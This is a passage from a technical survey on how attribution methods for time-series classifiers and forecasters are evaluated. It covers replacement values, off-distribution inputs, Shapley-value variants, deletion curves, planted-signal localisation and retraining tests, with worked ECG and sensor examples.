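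| Shapley values | Players, replacement values and number of samples | Whether segments can replace one another or only work together |
| Linear surrogates | Altered copies and their weights | Any effect that depends on a combination of segments |
| Learned masks | Size, smoothness and replacement values | Whether a different mask would preserve the output equally well |
| FIT | Generator and number of samples | Effects that appear only in later predictions |
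| WinIT | Generator, window length and averaging rule | How the credit would change with another order of removal |

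## Replacement values and correlated time points

A trained network needs a number at every time point, so an attribution method cannot remove a segment from the input. It replaces the segment with other numbers or starts from a complete reference series. The response *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) therefore compares two full series, and part of it may come from something the replacement added, such as a sudden jump at the segment's edge.

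Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three ways to define a model's output when part of the input is "absent". A single-reference method fills the gap with one fixed set of values. An interventional method averages the output over many replacements, drawn without regard to the rest of the series. A conditional method averages only over replacements that are likely given the rest of the series. Interventional and conditional averages agree only when the inputs are independent. Time series rarely meet this condition because values at different times usually depend on each other (autocorrelation).

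### What each replacement tests

Suppose a patient's heart rate rises steadily from 80 to 120 over 40 minutes, and an analyst wants to score minutes 16 to 24, when the rate rises from 96 to 104. The readings just before and after this segment are 95 and 105.

| Replacement | Minutes 16 to 24 become | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 throughout, with jumps of 95 and 105 at the edges | The real readings against a stopped heart or a loose sensor |
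| Mean of this series | 100 throughout, with jumps of 5 | The rise within the segment, at about the same level |
| Mean of the training data, say 75 | 75 throughout, with jumps of 20 and 30 | A high heart rate against a typical one |
| Random noise | Readings that leap from minute to minute | A steady course against an erratic one |
| Blur (a centred moving average) | 96 to 104, as before | Detail finer than the averaging window |
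| Interpolation | 96 to 104, as before | Any departure from a straight line |
| Another patient's readings | A realistic course, probably with jumps at the edges | This patient's readings against the other patient's |
| Sample from a conditional generator | Probably close to 96 to 104 | Whatever the rest of the series does not predict |

Whether blur and interpolation remove a segment's information depends on its shape. If heart rate rises in a straight line, both methods return the original numbers, so the segment scores exactly zero for every model, even one that responds only to rising heart rates. On a sharp peak, they would remove most of what a model could respond to.

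The same name can also refer to different replacements. Many programs standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) points out that zero is then the mean. Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared sixteen replacement strategies on three datasets in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*. Their results for zero and for each series' own mean are identical throughout, presumably because every series already had a mean of zero, which would make two of the sixteen strategies the same.

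Random noise is a suitable replacement in the 2025 study's artificial series because their background is also random noise, but it would be a poor replacement for a smooth heart rate. In the artificial series, a noisy replacement looks like any other stretch without a signal, while a row of zeros creates a flat stretch unlike the rest of the background.

Papadeas and colleagues argue for replacing values with the average of the training series at each time point, because real data may never contain the zeros that some software uses by default. An average can be unrealistic too. If half the training heartbeats have a peak of height 1 at time point 100 and the other half have it at time point 200, the average has two peaks of height 0.5, which no heartbeat has. In most of their experiments, the choice between zero and the average made little difference. Taking replacement values from random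 training series helped slightly in preliminary tests but took far more computation.

The choice of reference series greatly changed the attribution scores in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026). The network receives 1.5 seconds of air pressure from 37 sensors on a wing section and assigns the beam supporting the section to one of six damage classes. With zeros as the reference, integrated gradients highlighted runs of time points at a few sensors near the front edge of the wing. With each sensor's mean as the reference, the scores were much smaller and fell on scattered single time points.

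The researchers then gave the network the reference series, which contained only the sensor means. It still classified about 50% of the test samples correctly at one wing angle and 62% at the other, compared with 92% and 89% for the full series. The means evidently contain much of the information the network uses. Integrated gradients can't capture that contribution when the means are the reference, because its scores only divide up the difference between the network's outputs for the full series and the reference.

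When every value was replaced with zero, accuracy fell to 17%, the level of guessing. This doesn't show that zeros are neutral, because the all-zero series are identical and the network assigns them all to the same class. With six equally common classes, it will be right one time in six, however high a probability it gives that class.

Replacement values can also come from another series, which changes the question again. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) picks a training series from a class of interest and looks for a few variables whose records, when copied from that series, make the model assign that class. For example, if a model reports a memory leak on a computer whose free memory keeps falling, the explanation may be that it would not have reported a leak if free memory had stopped falling. Replacing a variable's whole record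 avoids a jump between original and replacement values, but the new record may not fit the variables that were not replaced.

A conditional generator, such as the one Tonekaboni and colleagues trained for FIT, is meant to prevent such mismatches. The score then depends on both the generator and the explained model, so a poor generator can distort it even if the explained model is simple.

### Series unlike the training data

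Masking or substituting parts of a time series can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes this as a critical flaw of methods that alter the input in these ways, because the model's outputs may be unreliable.

In the invented heartbeat classifier, the problem affects one segment more than the other. Flattening the recorder click produces a trace that any newer recorder might have made, so the fall in probability from 0.96 to 0.08 is good evidence that the model relies on the click. Flattening the QRS complex leaves a T wave with no ventricular activation before it, which no real heart produces. The output of 0.95 may mean that the click alone is enough for the model, or it may only reflect how the network handles an impossible heartbeat. Splicing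 in a normal QRS complex from another patient would be a better test.

Schlegel and Keim report a pattern that may come from off-distribution inputs. In each of 3,636 sensor series, they replaced more and more of the high-scoring time points until the predicted class changed or they reached a limit. When they set single time points to zero, the prediction changed for exactly 1,777 series with six of their seven attribution methods. The same six methods gave the same number when the replacement was the dataset's maximum or minimum. Such exact agreement would be very unlikely if the count depended on which time points each method ranked highest. More likely, the network eventually assigned every altered series to one class, and 1,777 series had started in the other. Schlegel and Keim similarly suspect that the network recognises one class by a range of values and assigns everything else to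 the other.

Means are often a cautious choice for this reason. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) uses them because they are less likely than other values to take a series outside the range of realistic data. *ARTA* (2026), a method for training anomaly detectors on partly masked series, worked better on every benchmark when it filled the masked parts with each sensor's mean instead of zeros. The paper's explanation is that abrupt zeros change the scale of the data and give the detector a false cue. That is plausible, but the experiment measured how well the detector found anomalies and did not test for the cue.

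### Two models that agree on all realistic data

Autocorrelation causes a problem even if a replacement value is perfectly ordinary on its own, because the value may not fit its neighbours. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, illustrates this with series of two time points that always obey *x*₂ = *δx*₁. It compares two forecasting models:

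*f*₁ = *βx*₂ and *f*₃ = *βx*₂ + *γ*(*x*₂ − *δx*₁).

The bracketed term in *f*₃ is zero for every series that obeys the rule, so the two models make the same forecast for those series. Let *β* = *δ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5. For the series (2, 2), both models output 2. Setting *x*₁ to 0 leaves *f*₁ at 2 but raises *f*₃ to 3. Zero is a normal value for either time point, but the series (0, 2) cannot occur.

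A trained model could easily resemble *f*₃. With these numbers, *f*₃ equals 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₁, and any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit the data equally well. The data don't determine which pair training arrives at, so two training runs could give identical forecasts but different highlights. Neighbouring values in real series are not perfectly dependent, but they come close in the smoother parts of an ECG with 360 readings a second.

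The preprint proposes two conditions for a good attribution method. First, models that agree on all realistic data must receive the same scores. Second, an input must score zero if it is independent of the model's output once the other inputs are known. To test the second condition, the preprint adds random noise to the rule, so that *x*₁ only partly determines *x*₂, and introduces a third model, *f*₂ = *βx*₂ + *γx*₁. Under the two conditions, *x*₁ should score zero for *f*₁ and *f*₃ and above zero for *f*₂.

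| Method | Score of *x*₁ for *f*₁ | For *f*₂ | For *f*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime (a Shapley method for forecasts) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
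| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The saliency scores imply that *γ* and *δ* were both 0.5 in these experiments. All the Shapley, surrogate and gradient methods give *x*₁ a positive score for *f*₃. The preprint concludes that FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closest to meeting its conditions because their replacements take account of the rest of the series, but calls them only partly reliable.

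The table gives weak support for that ranking. FIT and WinIT score zero in all three columns, so they miss the real effect of *x*₁ in *f*₂, and a method that always returned zero would get the same scores. The preprint also counts TS-MULE's 0.01 for *f*₁ as a failure and Dynamask's 0.01 for *f*₂ as a success. All the evidence comes from linear formulas with two inputs, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does in trained networks.

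The preprint's theory also conflicts with its table. According to one of its proofs, SHAP credits *x*₁ under *f*₁ in both the interventional and the conditional version, but KernelSHAP gives *x*₁ a score of 0.00. This score is expected because changing *x*₁ never changes *f*₁ if *x*₂ stays the same. The preprint's calculation instead averages the output given *x*₁, which uses *x*₁ to predict *x*₂, so it applies only to the conditional version.

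### True to the model or true to the data

The formula for *f*₃ contains *x*₁, so a positive score is an error only if an explanation should describe the model's behaviour on realistic data alone. Suppose the two time points are consecutive readings and a faulty sensor records the first as zero. The forecast of *f*₃ would move from 2 to 3, while that of *f*₁ would not change. Anyone deciding whether the model can handle sensor faults needs to know this, and a score of zero would not show it. If the sensor never fails, the difference between the models has no practical effect.

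When the rule *x*₂ = *δx*₁ holds exactly, each input adds nothing once the other is known. Applied strictly, the preprint's second condition therefore gives both inputs of *f*₁ a score of zero, as though the forecast depended on neither.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same conflict for Shapley values. For a linear model, the interventional score of an input is its coefficient times its difference from its mean. Conditional scores use the known inputs to predict the unknown ones. If both time points have a mean of zero, the series (2, 2) has the following scores.

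| Model | Version | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | Interventional | 0 | 2 |
| *f*₃ | Interventional | −1 | 3 |
| *f*₁ | Conditional | 1 | 1 |
| *f*₃ | Conditional | 1 | 1 |

The conditional scores are the same for both models, as the preprint's first condition requires. But because *x*₁ reveals the value of *x*₂, they give *x*₁ half the credit for *f*₁, which never uses *x*₁. In a long series, the same effect could spread a highlight over many neighbours of the single time point a model uses. The highlight would look smooth and convincing, but its width would come from the data's autocorrelation.

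Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but conditional Shapley values also gave it credit because it is correlated with inputs that were. Critics of the conditional version consider this a mistake, and some make it an axiom that an input scores zero if changing it never changes the output. Others object that the interventional version runs the model on data points that can't exist. Chen, Janizek and colleagues think either version can be right, depending on whether the user wants to understand the model or the world.

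Their example for the model is a bank's loan decisions. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its mean. The experiment still shows that credit for features the model ignores would be of little use to a rejected applicant.

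To test how well the scores identify what matters in the world, one experiment used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It applied the scores to a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. But interventional scores did about as well with a different linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

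Conditional scores take a lot of computation because they need the expected output for many different sets of known inputs. For this reason, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the estimation as non-trivial, and it calls the choice between the two versions an ongoing debate. The estimation is even harder for a time series with hundreds of correlated time points.

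A score that credits a time point the model never uses is not faithful to what the model relies on. The same score may still be correct about where the data contain information, which is closer to what localisation measures. Interventional scores are therefore better for assessing faithfulness, provided that the series with replaced values are realistic enough for the model's response to be informative.

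### What changes with longer segments

Scoring a whole segment can remove the disagreement between *f*₁ and *f*₃. Replacing both time points together with (0, 0) gives a series that obeys the rule, and both models' outputs drop from 2 to 0. The segment therefore scores 2 for either model, but this score doesn't show how the effect divides between the two time points.

Longer segments also reduce the leakage of information from neighbours. Suppose the correlation between adjacent time points is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with every further step, and that the series is otherwise random. The two time points at the edges of a gap then predict this much of the variation at its centre:

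| Length of the gap | Share of variation at the centre that the edges predict |
|---|---|
| 1 time point | 90% |
| 9 time points | 52% |
| 39 time points | 3% |

A conditional generator can almost restore a single missing time point, so that point may score close to zero even if the model depends heavily on it. With 39 missing time points, the generator has to make up most of the content. The score can then show the effect of losing that content, but the generator's errors also affect the score more.

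Replacing a longer segment with a fixed value usually makes the series less realistic. In the ECG sampled 360 times a second, a flat stretch of 36 time points lasts a tenth of a second and could look like the pause between two waves. A flat stretch of 300 time points removes most of a heartbeat. Very short replacements can also be unrealistic, since a single zero in the middle of a high wave creates a spike that no heart produces.

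In one test, Löffler and colleagues replace segments around high-scored time points to break the correlation between neighbours. They warn that this favours methods whose highlights are already contiguous and can misjudge a model that uses scattered time points. In Schlegel and Keim's experiment on the 3,636 sensor series, setting the time points with the highest saliency to zero changed 1,777 predictions, while setting segments of 50 time points to zero changed 3,425. Zeroing segments may have removed information that neighbouring time points would otherwise have preserved, or the long flat stretches may themselves have changed the predictions. Replacing the same segments with realistic ones from other series of the same class would help separate these explanations by avoiding the flat stretches.

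## How highlights are tested against the model

Researchers can check a method's ranking of the time points in a series by replacing the top-ranked points and measuring how much the model's output changes. They can also compare the highlight with a signal planted in the data, retrain the model on altered series, or scramble the model's weights. These tests measure different properties, so a highlight can pass one and fail another.

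### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek and colleagues introduced the deletion test for images, and in 2019 Schlegel and colleagues became the first to apply it to time series classification. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a version that runs in both directions. They replace time points a few at a time, starting with the most relevant, and record the predicted probability after each step. Then they return to the original series and start with the least relevant. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves,

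DS = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*L*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ),

where *m* is the number of steps, *M*ᵢ is the probability after *i* steps with the most relevant time points first, and *L*ᵢ is the probability with the least relevant first. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if replacing top-ranked time points lowers the probability more than replacing bottom-ranked ones.

In the example of the heartbeat classifier that relies on a recorder click, a method that ranks the click first makes the first curve drop to 0.08 at once while the second stays near 0.96, so the degradation score is about 0.88. If a method ranks the QRS complex first and the click last, the curves swap and the score is about −0.87. The test correctly penalises this second ranking, even though a cardiologist would prefer it, because the test measures faithfulness to the model.

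An insertion test starts from a fully replaced series and restores the most relevant time points first, so a good ranking should raise the output quickly. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement values, restoring the top ten time points gives the same series as deleting all the others. The insertion curve is then the least-relevant-first deletion curve in reverse, and a degradation score that covers the whole series already includes it. Baer and colleagues stop after replacing half of the time points, which leaves out the early part of the insertion curve, where only a few top-ranked segments have been restored. Their score therefore doesn't measure whether those segments are enough for the prediction.

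A falling deletion curve is weak evidence on its own that a model relies on the highlighted time points, because replacing random points usually lowers the output too. The curve for a random ranking serves as a control. A random ranking has an expected degradation score of zero, because reversing it gives another random ranking.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests explanations of forecasts against random rankings. It draws 30 series at random from a panel of 174,685 and measures the gap between the curves in attribution order and in random order. The attribution order did clearly better on average in both of the study's tests, but in the deletion test the standard deviation of the gap was about as large as its mean. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the attribution order would do no better than a random one for about one series in six. The study claims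 only that the method is faithful across a population of series, so someone looking at a single forecast can't assume that its highlight is faithful.

### Contributions that cancel

Many deletion tests replace a batch of time points before measuring the output again. The results can be misleading when some contributions are positive and others negative, because they can cancel out. Suppose a model's output is 1, the sum of four contributions: 3, −3, 1 and 0. Deleting the two largest in absolute value leaves 1 + 0 = 1, so the output doesn't change. Deleting the two smallest leaves 3 − 3 = 0, so it does. A test based on the change in output therefore gives the worse ranking the better score.

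Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, propose to delete one value at a time and add up the size of every movement. Their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σₖ ‖*F*(*x*ₖ) − *F*(*x*ₖ₊₁)‖₁, for *k* from 0 to *K* − 1,

where *F* gives the probabilities of all classes and *x*ₖ is the series without the *k* values that have the highest absolute scores. In the example, the better ranking moves the output from 1 to −2 and back to 1, a total of 6. The worse ranking moves it by only 1. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-scored values first, and there a small total is good.

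Cancellation can affect comparisons between attribution methods in practice. Jang and colleagues compared explanations of a recurrent network that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. They ranked the same integrated gradients scores in two ways and compared both rankings with Extrmask and ContraLSP, two newer methods that learn masks.

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% of values | CPD for the first 50 values |
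|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |

In the first column, where lower is better, sorting the same integrated gradients scores by signed value instead of absolute value moved the method from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it. The signed order ranks values by how much they support the prediction, and the absolute order ranks them by how much they affect it in either direction, so a fair comparison has to use the same criterion for all methods.

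Jang and colleagues point out that alternating between positive and negative contributions can inflate the new measure. Suppose a model adds four contributions, 3, 3, −3 and −3, and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid function. Deleting them in that order moves the probability by a total of 1.00. Deleting them in the order 3, −3, 3, −3 moves it by a total of 1.81, because each deletion undoes the previous one and the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. Neither order is a better ranking, since all four contributions are equally large. Replacing a single value with zero can also create a spike in a smooth series, and the measure would include any jump in the prediction that the spike causes.

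Jang and colleagues use the name TIMING for an attribution method that they test with this measure. It is a variant of integrated gradients. The standard path from a zero reference scales up the whole series together, so the relations between time points stay the same throughout. Jang and colleagues object that such a path can't show what happens when part of a pattern disappears, and that the scaled-down series may be unlike the training data. TIMING instead scales up only the values marked by a random mask *M* and holds the rest at their actual values. For variable *d* at time *t*, one mask gives the score

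*x*ₜ,d *M*ₜ,d ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*αM* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*) / ∂*x*ₜ,d] d*α*,

where *F* is now the probability of the predicted class. The final score is the average over masks that include the value. The masks consist of segments, so neighbouring time points tend to change together. To save computation, the program draws a new mask at each step of a single path instead of following a separate path for every mask.

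The earlier example of two abnormal beats shows how TIMING differs from standard integrated gradients. If the beats play identical roles, standard integrated gradients gives each 0.45, whether the classifier needs one beat or both. When a TIMING mask covers only one of them, that beat's score equals its occlusion score, which is 0 if either beat is enough and 0.9 if the classifier needs both. If half of the masks that cover a beat also cover the other, its average score is about 0.23 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. TIMING can therefore distinguish the two classifiers, but its scores no longer add up to the change in output, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

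On six real datasets, TIMING had the highest cumulative prediction difference or tied for it, but its lead over integrated gradients varied greatly. With zeros as replacement values, TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients scored 0.752 on the Boiler dataset, but on Freezer the scores were 0.409 and 0.405. On the intensive care data, TIMING scored 0.366 compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients when zeros were used, and 0.177 compared with 0.172 when averages were used. The difference with averages is smaller than the standard errors of 0.011.

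The older tests rank the methods quite differently from the new measure, cumulative prediction difference. ContraLSP changed the most predictions of the 14 methods when 20% of the values were masked, but it had the lowest cumulative prediction difference. TIMING was close to the bottom half in the first test and came first in the second. Cancellation probably explains part of the reversal, since Jang and colleagues found that mask methods tend to give zero importance to values that count against the prediction. But their experiments don't separate this effect from the new measure's tendency to reward erratic movements.

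### When a flat line resembles one class

Deletion tests rely on the assumption that replacing an important segment will change the model's prediction. Suppose a classifier assigns a flat line to class 1. Flattening the highlighted segment of a class 1 series then changes the prediction little, so even a good highlight gets a low score. Flattening the highlighted pattern in a class 0 series moves the prediction to class 1, so the highlight gets a high score.

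Baer and colleagues looked for such differences on four datasets, using two types of convolutional network and five attribution methods. They took 300 test series per class and replaced time points in steps of 2% of the series. To penalise differences between classes, they subtract half the gap between the class averages:

DS_c = mean DS − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|.

With two equally large classes, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class averages. For example, occlusion had a mean degradation score of 0.103 on the FordB dataset of engine noise, with the InceptionTime network and zeros as replacement values. The adjusted score was 0.015, so the class averages must have been about 0.19 and 0.015, neither of which is close to the mean.

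The same ranking can score differently depending on the replacement value. For FordB, replacing time points with 0.5 instead of 0 raised the adjusted score to 0.039, while replacing them with −1 lowered it to −0.076. On the Wafer dataset, occlusion with InceptionTime had a mean score of 0.278 with zeros and −0.204 with random noise, although the highlights were identical. A paper that reported only one of these two scores would either recommend the method or call it worse than random, depending on which replacement it used.

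Baer and colleagues attribute these differences to what the classifiers have learned to associate with particular values. The results fit this explanation, and so does Schlegel and Keim's earlier finding that six methods changed exactly the same number of predictions. Giving the network a completely flat series and recording which class it chooses would test the explanation more directly. If it chooses class 1, a low degradation score for that class shows that flattening has little effect but doesn't show that the highlight is poor. Replacing the segment with one from the other class would be a more informative test.

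Unequal class sizes make an average even harder to interpret. About 89% of the test series in the Wafer dataset belong to one class. If a method scored 0.4 on that class and 0 on the other, its average over the whole test set would be 0.36. If the scores were reversed, the average would be 0.04. Sampling equal numbers from each class removes the effect of class size, but only separate scores for each class show how much the method's results differ between them.

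### Signals planted in artificial data

Researchers can avoid replacement values by measuring localisation, which is how well the highlights match the position of a known pattern. Baer's (2026) software package *xaitimesynth* adds a class-specific pattern to a background such as random noise and records its position. The package's measures include the share of the total attribution score that falls inside the pattern, the share of the *K* highest-scoring time points that fall inside it, and whether the single highest-scoring point does.

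The same highlight can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the planted segment covers 30 of 100 time points, and a method puts half of its total score on one time point inside the segment and spreads the rest evenly over the 70 outside. The method passes the third measure because its highest score is inside the segment. It gets 0.5 on the first measure. On the second, with *K* = 30, it gets only 1/30, because 29 of its top 30 time points are outside the segment.

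In 2020, Ismail and colleagues compared saliency methods on artificial multivariate series with planted signals. They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers on these series, then measured how much of each highlight contained the signal (precision) and how much of the signal it covered (recall). The methods often failed to identify which variables mattered at a particular time. Ismail and colleagues traced much of this failure to scores that did not properly separate time from variables. If the signal is in one variable at time 20, for example, a method may mark the right time but spread the score over every variable. They improved the results by first scoring each time point as a whole, then scoring the variables within it and combining the two scores.

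A localisation score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the whole planted signal and nothing else. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If the planted signal is a rise in level lasting 60 time points, a model can recognise it from the jump at its start. A faithful highlight would then mark only a few time points and miss most of the planted segment. Baer also warns that the procedure that creates the data may introduce other differences between the classes, which the model could use as shortcuts.

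Even ordinary preprocessing can create such a difference. One dataset in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* has series of 150 time points with noise of variance 1. In each series, 60 neighbouring points are raised by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. Standardising each series then moves the average of the other 90 points to about −0.36 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. These points now carry information about the class, but a localisation test counts any highlight on them as an error.

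The study compared localisation with the degradation score on eight artificial datasets. In each, both classes contained the same type of pattern, but it was stronger or longer in one class. Localisation was better for that class in seven datasets, while the degradation score was better for the other class in six. The results for occlusion scores of a ResNet classifier on the data with weak and strong waves were as follows.

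| Measure | Weak wave | Strong wave |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Degradation score, replacing with zeros | 0.561 | 0.231 |

Across the datasets and classes, the rank correlation between deletion and localisation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A deletion test therefore can't replace a localisation test on real data, where no one knows the true location of the signal.

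Part of the disagreement may come from the task. Every training series contains a wave, so deleting the whole wave produces a series that belongs to neither class, and the network's output then depends on how it happens to generalise. If each dataset had included a class without a wave, deletion would at least have produced a series the network had learned to classify.

*TIMING* also reports a difference between localisation and sensitivity. On an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature, ContraLSP recovered 85% of the planted signal on Jang and colleagues' recall measure, compared with 43% for TIMING. TIMING had the higher cumulative prediction difference, at 0.208 compared with 0.158. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that ContraLSP recovers the true signal at the expense of explaining the model. They would be right if the network ignored part of the signal, but the new measure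 could also have favoured TIMING for the reasons given above.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the problem by deriving the correct importance scores from the model. They start with artificial pictures of birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. They trace each bird's outline and record its distance from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 time points. To find a wing's importance, they remove the wing from the picture, trace the outline again and measure the change in the model's output. These scores measure faithfulness, and they remain valid even if the model has learned a shortcut.

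When converting pictures to series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that the distances remain comparable. But removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, which would move later parts of the bird to different time points. The change in the model's output could therefore include the effect of this shift as well as that of the missing wing.

### Retraining on altered series

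A deletion test may change the output because the altered series is unlike the data the model was trained on. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for images called remove and retrain. Researchers replace the top-ranked inputs in all the training and test data, train a new model, and measure how far its accuracy falls. A related test trains a new model on only the top-ranked inputs and measures its accuracy.

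Retraining exposes the model to the replacement values during training, but it tests a different model. Suppose researchers flatten the recorder click in every trace and train the heartbeat classifier again. The new model could learn to use the QRS complex and classify nearly as well as the original. The click would then appear unimportant, although the original model relied on it. A new model might also do well when trained on only the click or only the QRS complex. Retraining therefore measures where the data contain useful information, and a good score doesn't establish that the highlights show what the original model relied on.

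The new model can also learn from the pattern of replacements. Suppose a method always highlights the start of class 0 series and the end of class 1 series. After replacement, the new model can identify the class from the position of the flat stretch. Its accuracy stays high, so the method fails the test even if the highlights were right.

According to Baer and colleagues, Turbé and colleagues (2023) included altered series in the model's training data, which reduces the mismatch between training and test series without training a new model for every attribution method. The original and altered series then go through the same network. The results apply to a network trained this way, but one trained on ordinary series might rely on different segments. The same doubt applies more strongly to Pandey and colleagues' results, because they used a second model to score masked histories.

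In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) replace the highlighted time points in four ways and measure how much accuracy a committee of independently trained classifiers loses. If several classifiers lose accuracy, the highlighted segment probably contains information about the class. But a highlight on a shortcut that only the explained model uses would score poorly on this test.

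Jang and colleagues note a further problem with tests that measure accuracy, which is that accuracy depends on the true labels. Suppose the hospital moves the old recorder to another ward, where the click no longer indicates the diagnosis. Flattening the click would now make the classifier more accurate. A test that requires accuracy to fall would therefore reject a highlight on the click, even though the model relies on it. A test that measures the change in output would accept the highlight.

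### Randomised weights and repeated runs

Replacing a model's weights with random numbers should change any highlight that depends on what the model has learned. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They randomised its layers one after another, starting at the output, and correlated each new highlight with the original. The correlation fell close to zero for most of the 12 attribution methods, but it fell more slowly and never quite reached zero for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals on the way back).

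The test can reveal that a highlight partly reflects something other than the learned weights, such as the shape of the heartbeat or the structure of the network. Passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favor. A method that generated random scores from the network's weights would also pass, because its scores would change completely whenever the weights changed. Arends and colleagues ran the test on only one network, so the remaining correlations might differ for other diagnoses.

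They also trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of nine diagnoses, using more than 870,000 ECGs in total. SmoothGrad's highlights were the most consistent between networks, with a mean correlation of 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM's were the least consistent, at 0.29. The randomisation test suggests that SmoothGrad's consistency may not be a strength, because any part of a highlight that doesn't depend on the learned weights will look similar in every network.

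Low consistency is equally hard to interpret. Separately trained networks may rely on different parts of the input, as in Madhyastha and Jain's experiments on text. One could check this by running a deletion test on each network with the highlights from all ten. If each network's output changes most when its own highlight is deleted, the highlights probably reflect real differences between the networks.

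Stability tests ask instead how much a highlight changes when the series changes slightly. One common measure is the largest relative change,

max ‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *E*(*x*)‖ / ‖*E*(*x*)‖,

where *E* gives the attribution scores and *δ* ranges over all changes smaller than a chosen limit. A method that always marks the middle of the series would be perfectly stable. An unstable highlight may also be right, because a little noise can move a series across a boundary where the model starts to use a different segment. A stability test therefore measures neither faithfulness nor localisation, and its results are useful only together with a test that does.

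The Attribution Stability Indicator, which Schlegel and Keim introduced in 2023, is closer to a deletion test despite its name. As Baer and colleagues describe it, the indicator combines the effect on the prediction with the correlation between the original and altered series. A highlight scores well if a small alteration to the series has a large effect on the prediction. For example, changing a prediction by flattening 15 time points, with a correlation of 0.98, counts for more than changing it by flattening 100, with a correlation of 0.6. But an altered series can be unrealistic and still have a high correlation with the original, since adding a single false spike to a long ECG would barely lower the correlation.

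### Tests that repeat the method's own calculation

Some methods do well in a test because they calculate almost the same thing as the test. Occlusion can replace a single time point with zero, which is also the first step of a deletion test that uses zeros. In Baer and colleagues' experiments, occlusion often scored slightly better than the other methods when the test used zeros. This is evidence that occlusion ranks time points well for that change, but the comparison was not neutral between methods.

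Miró-Nicolau and colleagues provide a clearer case in an experiment on tables of three input features. They define a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value falls by one hundredth. For such a small step, this change is nearly proportional to the gradient. As expected, the gradient method scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the true importance, while the next best method scored 0.78. The result would probably have been different if they had defined importance by setting the feature to zero.

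As another example, Sarpong and Commey describe evaluations that check whether the attribution scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the difference between the model's outputs for the actual series and a reference. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy this condition by design, so they pass automatically. A method that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary time point would pass too.

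Researchers have proposed several ways to make the tests fairer, including using more than one replacement value. Baer and colleagues mention that Serramazza and colleagues average the results of different replacement strategies. This reduces the influence of any single strategy, but it can hide disagreement between them. For example, the scores of 0.278 and −0.204 for occlusion on Wafer would average to 0.037, so reporting both would be more useful. Random rankings and separate results for each class address other weaknesses, and both are easy to add once a deletion test is running.

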